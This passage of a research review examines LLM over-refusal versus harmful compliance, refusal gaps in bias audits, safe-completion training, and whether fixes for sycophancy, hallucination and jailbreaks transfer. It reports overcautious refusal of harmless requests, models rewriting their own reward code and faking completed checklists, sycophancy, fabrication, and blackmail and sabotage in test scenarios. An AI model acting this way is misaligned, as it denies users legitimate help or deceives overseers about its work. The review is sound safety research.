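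The audit also can't show how much lowering one error rate raises the other, because nobody adjusted a model and measured it again. The closest evidence comes from successive versions of the same model family. Between Llama 3 and 3.1, over-refusal fell by two thirds and harmful compliance rose by less than the margin of error. Between Qwen 1.5 and 2, harmful compliance fell sharply while over-refusal more than tripled, but both fell in Qwen 2.5. So developers sometimes trade one error for the other, but a model that gets better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones can improve on both.

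This seems to contradict the strong correlation in the original OR-Bench study between refusing toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones. The results probably differ partly because the original OR-Bench study counted refusals of toxic prompts, while Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe answers. A model that answers a toxic prompt by disputing its premise looks permissive in the OR-Bench study but safe in theirs.

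Harmful compliance is also harder to measure than over-refusal. Two language models used as judges agreed closely on over-refusal (a correlation of 0.99) but poorly on harmful compliance (0.36). For Llama 3.1 8B on ToxiGen, one judge put the harmful compliance rate at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. Measurement errors like these weaken any correlation, so they may hide some of the trade-off. A human check doesn't settle which judge was right. The paper describes the check as covering 50 cases on which the judges disagreed, but reports that the person agreed with one judge 47 times and with the other 41 times. Those counts are impossible if the judges disagreed on all 50 cases, because the person could agree with at most one judge on each.

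The averages also hid differences between groups. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latino people, compared with 8.6% of ToxiGen's harmless prompts overall. Llama 3 8B refused a message whose writer was proud to be Jewish. Al Hasan and Biswas's results don't support their claim that models consistently protect disabled people less. Airavata's rate of unsafe answers was highest for prompts about mental disability (9.0%), but DeepSeek-R1 7B's rate was lower for that group than for any of the other 12.

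### The refusals that bias audits leave out

Earlier fairness studies had found unequal refusal rates. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary bias audits would detect them. Many audits remove refusals before scoring, on the reasonable grounds that a polite refusal contains almost nothing to score.

The researchers wrote 60 prompts about people who were either American or North Korean and who had, or had recovered from, a mental health condition. Prompts in the first dataset asked models how they would feel about situations such as renting the person a room. Prompts in the second asked what someone should do in settings such as housing assistance. Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, in versions with 4 to 8 billion parameters, each answered two phrasings of every prompt, giving 360 replies per dataset. A filter then removed replies that contained phrases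 such as "I cannot" or had fewer than 50 characters. The researchers checked all 67 removals from the first dataset by hand, but only one of the 91 from the second. The other 90 opened with a refusal phrase, which had always marked a real refusal in the first dataset.

Without four false alarms, that left 154 refusals, all by Llama:

| Dataset | Refused, American | Refused, North Korean | Ratio |
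| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feelings | 20 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 2.15 |
| Actions | 33 of 60 | 58 of 60 | 1.76 |

The filter was fragile. It originally missed 20 of Llama's refusals about North Koreans because it searched for "I can't" with a straight apostrophe and those refusals used a curly one. Before the researchers corrected this, the ratio on the second dataset was only 1.15.

They then put the refusals back and ran seven bias instruments on all the replies. Three were conventional tools. Bias-Lexicon and HurtLex look for listed words, and toxic-bert is a classifier trained on toxic comments. The other four were language models that judged whether a reply was biased. None of the seven identified the gap in refusals.

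HurtLex seemed to flag refusals as hurtful. Its ratio of North Korean to American scores rose from 0.79 to 1.18 on the first dataset and from 0.92 to 1.50 on the second. But the program split "can't" into "can" and "t", and HurtLex lists "can" as a hurtful word. Without that entry, the ratios fell to 0.77 and 0.97. Toxic-bert flagged no refusals, and the two Gemma judges flagged most replies of any kind.

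Adding the refusals made the nationality gap look smaller on the instruments that could distinguish between replies. The Llama judge's ratio fell from 2.38 to 2.03 on the first dataset and from 6.19 to 4.88 on the second. The Mistral judge's ratio fell from 4.96 to 3.78 on the first dataset, and the judge flagged nothing on the second.

If an instrument scores every refusal as zero, a group's average score is (1 − *q*) × *m*, where *q* is the share of prompts refused and *m* is the average score of the remaining answers. For a given *m*, a higher refusal rate lowers the group's average.

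On the first dataset, the model gave 160 answers about Americans and 137 about North Koreans, out of 180 replies each. Suppose a judge flags 32 of the answers about Americans (20%) and 66 of those about North Koreans (48%), a ratio of 2.4. If the refusals are also counted and the judge flags none of them, the rates fall to 32 of 180 (18%) and 66 of 180 (37%), and the ratio to 2.1. The biased answers are the same, but the gap shrinks because the model refuses more often when asked about North Koreans.

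An instrument that evaluates one reply at a time can't detect the disparity, because "I can't assist with that request" looks the same whichever group the prompt named. The Llama judge did flag 17 of the refusals, and its explanations described 10 of them as unequal service. But it described some refusals of American prompts the same way, because it had no way to compare the two groups' refusal rates.

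Kashif and colleagues infer that a better word list or judge prompt probably would not solve this. That is right for tools that look for offensive content, but slightly too strong as a general rule. A program that only labels each reply "refusal" or "not refusal" also reads replies one at a time, yet comparing its labels by group gives the ratio of 2.15 directly. The audit has to record refusals as a separate result and compare the groups.

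The study shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how common it is. All the refusals came from one small model, and the prompts were designed to expose bias. The choice of North Korea also complicates the result, because a model may have learned to be cautious about a country under sanctions, which isn't the same as prejudice against its people. Kashif and colleagues recommend repeating the test on groups without that complication.

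It is also unclear which group the refusals harmed. When the models answered, the Llama and Mistral judges flagged far more bias in the answers about North Koreans, so some refusals may have prevented a prejudiced reply. But Llama would have refused almost every time someone in a housing office used it to help a North Korean tenant.

### Judging the output instead of the request

OpenAI's answer to the refusal problem is to train models on *safe completions*. A model trained to refuse decides whether a request is acceptable and then either helps fully or declines. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* compares responses to two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's o3 answered the neutral prompt in full and flatly refused the one that sounded more suspicious. GPT-5, which was trained on safe completions, declined to give the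 details even for the neutral prompt, but pointed to safety standards and offered to draft questions for the supplier.

The new training gives each reply a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both from 0 to 1, and multiplies them to get the reward. Suppose a full answer to a dangerous question has *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, a bare refusal has *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, and a reply that explains the risk and suggests a legal alternative has *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6. So a bare refusal gets a higher reward than a dangerous answer but a lower one than almost any useful reply that stays within the rules. A bare refusal also gets the lowest mark on the four-point helpfulness scale that OpenAI uses for testing.

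OpenAI tested the method by training two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, one using safe completion and the other taught to refuse, and running both on about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion version was safer on *dual-use* prompts, which could serve either a good or a bad purpose. It was about as safe on the others, though slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illegal activity. When the replies to malicious prompts were safe, those from the safe-completion version were more helpful by over a point on average. In a separate comparison on 2,000 prompts, human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion version's replies safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version, and found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of cases and less helpful in 30%.

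When safe completions fail, the replies also seem to be less harmful. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. This comparison is less controlled, because the two models differ in many other ways.

This is good evidence that a developer can reduce bare refusals without making a model less safe overall. It is weaker evidence about users because the reviewers judged replies to other people's questions.

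Independent tests are less encouraging. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, wrote harmless, dual-use and malicious versions of 115 tasks and tested 20 models. They sorted the replies to the dual-use versions by how the model had responded, and another model judged whether each was safe:

| Response to a dual-use request | Judged unsafe |
| --- | --- |
| Answers the original request directly | 52% |
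| Stays on the topic but gives only general information | 58% |
| Turns the request into a safer task and helps with that | 19% |

General answers were therefore no safer than direct ones, although OpenAI's method recommends them for many restricted topics. Uppaal and colleagues explain that a general answer can still reveal a mechanism or a weak point. Models may also give general answers mostly to the riskiest prompts, which would explain some of the difference. The judge's harm ratings for dual-use replies also differed from the average human rating by 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.56 for individual people's ratings.

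The models were also sensitive to wording. When the researchers phrased each dual-use request in five ways, the models answered all five versions safely for only 53% of the requests. Judged by the worst case, that is a serious weakness, because an attacker can keep rephrasing. When asked separately about one of these prompts, GPT-5.4 often recognized that it should have limited its answer or refused, so better recognition of risky requests would not by itself fix those failures.

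For requests that include images, safe completion was still rare in 2025. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) found the highest rates in the GPT-5 family, which averaged only 7.9%. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a more cautious approach: the model still refuses, but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. This gives an attacker less useful information, but a researcher with a legitimate question still doesn't get the answer.

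### What counts as a partial answer

A test that scores every reply as either a refusal or an answer can't record replies that do some of each. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 prompts about protein design. Each task had three versions that differed only in the protein: an ordinary human one, one from a dangerous microbe, or one from a tightly controlled microbe or toxin. Refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across models. On the riskiest version, nine of 18 models often hedged but still helped, which a refusal rate alone would not show.

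Weidener and colleagues argue that refusal rate is a poor way to rank models. They prefer *Youden's J*, which here is roughly the share of risky prompts refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although it ranked seventh by overall refusal rate.

The finer scoring scale is a clear improvement, but it doesn't settle which refusals are correct. The paper presents its prompts as legitimate research, but gives models credit for refusing the riskiest third. One of those prompts asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be the start of a treatment. A biologist might call a refusal here an error, while a biosecurity expert might call it a success.

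### Refusal rates by group, and what companies publish

Kashif and colleagues recommend a *two-channel audit*, which reports how often a model refuses prompts about each group and, separately, how biased its answers are. For Llama on the first dataset, the refusal channel would show 33% for Americans and 72% for North Koreans. The researchers also want a third category for replies that open with a disclaimer such as "as an AI" and then answer. These made up 28 of the 160 answers about Americans and 8 of the 137 about North Koreans, so hedging was more common for Americans, while refusal was more common for North Koreans.

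Some studies already work this way. Khorramrouz and Levy broke down refusals by group and labeled compliance with a disclaimer separately. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) also counts "soft refusals", in which a model avoids a request by continuing the conversation, for example by asking for context it doesn't need. *Silenced Biases* (2025) warns that refusals can make a model look fair when it has only avoided the questions, and cites a fairness benchmark on which GPT-4 refused 98% of the time.

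Measuring refusals and answers separately still leaves a problem. If a model refuses the prompts about one group that would have produced its worst answers, the remaining answers will make the model look less biased than it is. Readers therefore need to interpret the two results together.

Current system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, cover harmful and harmless requests but mostly treat fairness as a separate subject. The main safety measure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the "safe completion rate", which measures how often the model's replies and any actions stay within OpenAI's rules. A bare refusal would presumably count as a safe completion. A separate chart compares this safety with helpfulness on legitimate requests, and Astra does better than earlier models on both. Refusing still counts as success in jailbreak tests, and OpenAI reports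 that Astra refused 91.5% of cybersecurity jailbreak requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The card's section on safe completions gives separate results for users under 18 but doesn't break refusals down by the group a request mentions.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also reports both kinds of error. Anthropic tested Mythos, the version for vetted customers, which rarely refused harmless requests but responded badly to harmful ones somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. The public version, Fable, has extra filters for biology and cybersecurity, which Anthropic says block some harmless requests, so the public probably gets refusals more often than the Mythos result suggests. Vals AI had reported that Fable 5, the previous public version, refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

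A low overall refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for requests about one group. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of harmless requests. If 1% of those requests had mentioned a particular group, and all the refusals had been among them, the refusal rate for requests mentioning that group would have been 8%. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the overall rate can't rule it out.

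### What each community gains and gives up

| Community | Judging the output | Scoring partial answers separately | Reporting refusals by group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NLP | Can score replies with no single right answer, but needs a judge where a label used to be enough | Gets more informative scores, but more disputes over labels | Sees what an average hides, but needs prompts that differ only in the group |
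| HCI | Users get a reason or an alternative, but graders decide what was useful | Can compare how people react to each kind of reply, but still has to observe what they do next | Learns who goes without help, but not what it costs them |
| Fairness | Sees fewer bare refusals, but the alternatives may be worse for some groups | Can detect unequal hedging, but has fewer cases in each category | Gains the missing measurement, but loses the convenience of a single bias score |
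| Alignment | Can reward useful caution, but a model may exploit whatever the judge misses | Gets a finer training signal, but at a higher cost | Can find gaps in the training data, but can't safely train on equal rates alone |
| Security | Disguising a purpose helps attackers less, but each partial answer may give them something | Can detect leaks that a refusal rate misses, but loses a simple pass or fail | Can find inconsistent safeguards, but so can attackers |

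Security researchers give up the most under safe completions, because an attacker can ask for several harmless-looking pieces and combine them, and a test that scores each reply separately won't detect this. For a few extremely dangerous subjects, a flat refusal may be justified even though it also blocks legitimate researchers, particularly if they can apply for access as Anthropic's vetted customers do. For most sensitive questions, including those about medication, an explanation or a safer alternative is better for the user and gives an attacker very little help.

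Reporting refusals by group has the fewest drawbacks. It doesn't require retraining a model or agreeing on the ideal reply, and an audit that filters out refusals has already identified the ones it would report.

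## Does a fix for one behavior carry over to others?

A developer who retrains a chatbot to refuse fewer harmless questions may also change how often it flatters people or makes things up. If these behaviors share a cause, one change in training could reduce several of them; otherwise, each needs its own fix. They could also be linked so that fixing one makes another worse.

Some side effects are already known. In the warmth experiment, training for a kinder tone increased factual errors and sycophancy but left the refusal rate for plainly harmful requests roughly unchanged.

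### Signs of a shared cause

If preference training rewards whatever pleases a rater, it could plausibly produce both flattery and confident fabrication. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, was an early test of how far such habits spread. They trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded cheating, first by agreeing with a user's politics and later by altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. They then gave the models access to the code that calculated their reward. A model trained on the whole series rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.1%. Retraining it to behave well on the early tasks made this rarer but didn't eliminate it, so the fix carried over only in part.

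In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for a link between these behaviors inside the network. They had six models answer trivia questions and trained a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones by how much each neuron (a small computing unit) contributed. The classifier did this fairly well using fewer than one neuron in a thousand. They then multiplied the activity of the neurons linked to false answers by factors from 0 to 3 while the models were running. As the factor rose, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, give way to a user who disagreed and comply with harmful requests.

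Gao and colleagues call the common tendency *over-compliance*, meaning that the model satisfies a request even when the result is false or unsafe. An invented answer fits this description because it gives the user something, while "I don't know" does not. If they are right, reducing over-compliance should reduce hallucination, sycophancy and harmful compliance together. It would probably also increase over-refusal, since the model would be less likely to satisfy harmless requests too.

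A later replication supports only part of this. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, also found small sets of neurons that predicted false answers. But when they silenced those neurons in Gemma 3 4B, its accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop may be unrelated to hallucination. It is also odd that accuracy fell at all if these neurons promote false answers, but the model may have refused to answer more often, and the scoring counted refusals as wrong.

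The choice of neurons was also partly arbitrary. The method selected 22 neurons in Gemma across three sets of questions, but none of them for all three, and 19 were closely correlated with neurons it had left out. The selected neurons are probably better seen as indicators of hallucination than as its source. Cavus and colleagues tested only question answering, so the results on sycophancy and harmful requests still need to be replicated.

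Shared components can also make fixes conflict. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found that making a model more truthful weakened its refusal of harmful requests, because some of the same components were involved in both. If over-compliance explained both problems, we would expect the opposite, since a model that is less eager to please should be both more truthful and harder to misuse. Developers therefore can't tell from shared components alone whether fixing one behavior will help or hurt the other.

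### One method for sycophancy and jailbreaks

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) treats sycophancy and jailbreaks as the same failure. The model responds well to a plain request but badly once the prompt includes something that should make no difference. In sycophancy, that addition is the answer the user prefers, and in a jailbreak it is the text that disguises a harmful request.

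*Consistency training* uses the model's own good behavior as the example. The researchers record the model's reply to a plain prompt, add irrelevant material to the prompt, and train the model to give the same reply. In a second version, they train the model's internal activity to match its activity on the plain prompt. Neither version requires anyone to write ideal replies, and a developer who changes the model's rules can generate new examples from the updated model.

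The table shows how often two Google models avoided a wrong answer the user had suggested, how often jailbreaks succeeded on one test, and how often the models answered harmless requests written to resemble jailbreaks.

| Model | Training | Avoided the user's wrong answer | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 67.8% | 76.4% | 97.1% |
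| Gemma 3 27B | Match the reply | 79.5% | 11.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Match internal activity | 80.1% | 56.3% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 86.0% | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Match the reply | 89.2% | 2.9% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Match internal activity | 86.7% | 52.2% | 95.2% |

The reply-matching version nearly eliminated successful jailbreaks of Gemini on this test, but Gemini then refused about 27% of the harmless requests, up from 2%. The jailbreak training contained only requests that Gemini should refuse. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training would solve this, which is plausible, but they didn't try it.

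The sycophancy and jailbreak figures in the table come from separate training runs, and the researchers didn't check whether either run improved the other behavior. They showed that the same method works on both when applied to each separately.

The two versions also performed about equally well on sycophancy but very differently on jailbreaks, which gives some reason to doubt that the two failures are the same. Part of the difference on jailbreaks arises because the second version trains only on the text that follows the added material, so it has less effect on jailbreaks that put their text at the end.

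Consistency training can't correct a mistake that the model makes even when the user expresses no opinion. If the chatbot in the blood pressure exchange would cite the invented trial whatever the user believed, this training would teach it to cite the trial every time. The training also assumes that the user's opinion is irrelevant. That is reasonable for a multiple-choice question with a known answer, but a model that applied the assumption too broadly would also ignore a nurse's opinion about side effects.

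### Signs of separate causes

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) uses a standard of evidence from cognitive science called *double dissociation*. Two processes count as distinct if researchers can impair each one while leaving the other intact.

A language model's *activations* are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as it processes text. Researchers average the activations for replies that show a behavior and subtract the average for replies that don't. The result is a *direction* associated with that behavior. Adding the direction to the activations while the model is running is called *steering*, and it usually makes the behavior more common. Subtracting the direction usually makes it less common.

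Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, 2025) found separate directions for agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true claim and praising the user. They used simple sums and facts that the models could answer correctly when nobody had suggested an answer. For each behavior, the table shows how much it changed when the researchers steered it, averaged over the network's layers, and the largest change in either of the other two.

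| Model | False agreement: change | Largest side effect | Praise: change | Largest side effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 30B | 16.6 points | 1.0 | 9.3 points | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 10.4 points | 1.5 | 3.9 points | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 points | 0.6 | 38.8 points | 7.9 |

If false and genuine agreement really are separate, developers could reduce false agreement without making a model reject valid corrections, as happened when researchers trained a Llama model only to resist persuasion. Vennemeyer and colleagues steered false agreement up and genuine agreement down, but a single setting for agreement could have produced the same results. Before steering, the models agreed with practically every true claim and almost no false ones, so genuine agreement had almost no room to rise and false agreement had almost no room to fall. Turning a single setting up would therefore have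 increased mainly false agreement, and turning it down would have reduced mainly genuine agreement.

Two other findings are harder to explain that way. The directions for false and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers but nearly unrelated in the middle layers. On a harder test about common misconceptions, the larger Qwen model accepted the user's misinformation in 49.8% of replies before steering, which left plenty of room for change. Steering false agreement still changed false agreement 4.5 times as much as it changed genuine agreement. The results were less clear in long conversations. Steering false agreement made the model give way earlier, while steering genuine agreement hardly did, but both made it change its position more often, by similar amounts.

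The evidence that praise and agreement are separate is stronger, because steering toward false agreement could have increased praise but barely did. This separation is also less surprising, since praise and agreement consist of different words and a model should be able to produce one without the other.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divide sycophancy by apparent motive. They gave the model Gemma 2 9B 948 situations involving social pressure and instructed it to act out of warmth, a wish for approval or a fear of conflict. A judge model that saw only the replies identified the condition correctly 57.8% of the time. A simple classifier using the activations from layer 14 or any later layer always identified the motive.

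The replies differed somewhat more than this contrast suggests. Guessing among the judge's five categories would have been right about 20% of the time, but the judge recognized approval-seeking 72% of the time. The comparison also unfairly favored the activations, because the model had just read instructions that named the motive. Without those instructions, a classifier trained on situations that implied each motive still reached 96.7%, but Jain, Yost and Abdullah acknowledge that patterns in the situations' text could explain the separation. The classifier may therefore have recognized the kind of situation instead of a kind of sycophancy.

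Their other results suggest that the three motives share a mechanism. The strongest component was common to all three, and the motives relied mostly on the same attention heads, the parts of a network that pass information between words. When the researchers removed the directions specific to one motive, the model's output changed very little. A developer might reduce all three motives at once by targeting what they have in common.

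Whether a fix carries over may also depend on the model. Baez and colleagues compared giving in on facts with giving in on opinions. They trained a classifier on the activations for one kind and tested it on both. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Trained on | Tested on | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |
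| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |

Sycophancy on opinions and sycophancy on facts look much the same internally in Gemma but different in Llama. Steering showed the same contrast between the models. The researchers then reduced sycophancy in Llama with one combined direction and with two separate ones. With the combined direction, the lowest rates of giving in that they reached without spoiling the replies were 14% on opinions and 11% on facts. With separate directions, they were 7% and 9%. Treating the two kinds separately helped, but the combined direction alone achieved most of the reduction.

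A classifier shows that a model's activations contain information about a behavior, and steering shows that researchers can change the behavior through those activations, but neither shows how the behavior arose. Preference training could increase both praise and false agreement because raters like both, so the two behaviors could share a cause in training even if they have separate directions inside the model.

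### How far training carries over

Whether a fix carries over also depends on what it teaches. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training the same model, which few studies of sycophancy, hallucination or refusal do. However, it studied blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime in fictional scenarios, rather than those three behaviors.

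Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in scenarios similar to the test reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of them brought it down to about 1%. A dataset of conversations in which the model advised a user facing a dilemma achieved a similar result with one twenty-eighth as much data as that larger set. The model trained on it also did better on a broader audit, even though its training looked much less like the test.

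The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's written principles. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about those principles and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, though few of the stories related to blackmail.

A narrower fix may not carry over to other situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods. Similarly, a developer who trained a model on "Are you sure?" challenges could get an excellent score on pushback tests but learn little about whether the model still flatters people.

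These results justify limited optimism about broad training. Many alignment researchers explain sycophancy as a model exploiting a faulty reward, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop this.

Whether a fix carries over also depends on the model's earlier training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand. A fix that carries over in one company's model may therefore not carry over in another's.

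### Same effect, different causes

Some researchers group the behaviors by their effect on people. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places hallucination and sycophancy in one taxonomy of deception, which it defines as output that systematically creates or maintains false beliefs, whether or not the model intends to deceive. An earlier survey, *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), described sycophancy as "a new form of hallucination".

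The taxonomy helps find gaps in testing. Shi and colleagues distinguish *fabrication* (stating something false), *omission* (leaving out something important) and *pragmatic distortion* (misleading people with true statements). All 50 benchmarks they reviewed tested fabrication, but only nine tested omission and only three touched on distortion. In the blood pressure exchange, the invented trial is a fabrication, while the congratulation misleads mainly by leaving out that high blood pressure usually causes no symptoms. A developer who ran only the usual tests would probably catch the invented trial but miss the problem with the congratulation.

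The objection is that behaviors with the same effect can have different causes, and a fix has to address the cause. In Shi and colleagues' own example, a model tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports taking a supplement for anxiety. The model may lack accurate information, it may have learned to agree with what the user seems to believe, or it may be pursuing a goal such as keeping the user engaged. Better evidence would help in the first case, and a different reward would help in the second. The third would require changing or limiting the model's goals.

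They anticipate much of this objection by warning that fixes may not transfer and by separating misleading output that is a side effect of training from output that serves a goal. But their side-effect category includes both ignorance and learned agreement, which need different fixes. Refusal fits the taxonomy only in special cases, such as a chatbot that claims to be unable to discuss medication when in fact a policy forbids it. The taxonomy is therefore more useful to developers for deciding what to test than for deciding what to change.

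### An experiment that could separate the two views

Researchers could train several copies of one model, each against a single behavior: false agreement, flattery, invented citations or over-refusal. A control copy would get the same amount of unrelated training. They would then test every copy on every behavior. If the behaviors share a cause, training against one should reduce the others; otherwise, each copy should improve mainly on its own target.

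Suppose false agreement falls from 40% to 20% in the copy trained against it, and invented citations fall from 30% to 24%. If invented citations also fall to 24% in the control copy, the fix has not carried over. If they stay at 30% in the control, the training has removed half of the false agreement and a fifth of the invented citations, which would suggest that the two behaviors partly share a cause.

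Researchers have to test whether a fix carries over in both directions. If training against false agreement doesn't reduce invented citations, the reason may be that invented citations are harder to reduce. Researchers would also need to know that training against invented citations reduces them without changing how often the model falsely agrees. They would have to count correct answers and refusals of harmless requests as well, because a model that had only become more cautious would make fewer false statements, agree less and comply with fewer harmful requests, and could appear to have improved on all three behaviors.

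Even then, carry-over wouldn't prove a shared cause. A model that learned a general principle, such as giving honest advice, might improve on several behaviors that had arisen separately. To test the cause directly, researchers could run the experiment in reverse. They would reward one copy of the model only for agreement and another only for confident answers, then check which other behaviors appear. Denison and colleagues did something similar, but they trained their models on several kinds of cheating, so their result can't show what sycophancy alone would have led to. Gemma and Llama differed in the study by Baez and colleagues, so both versions of the experiment would need at least a few model families.

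Irpan and colleagues have already trained some models against sycophancy and others against jailbreaks, so an easy first step would be for them to test the first group on jailbreaks and the second on sycophancy.
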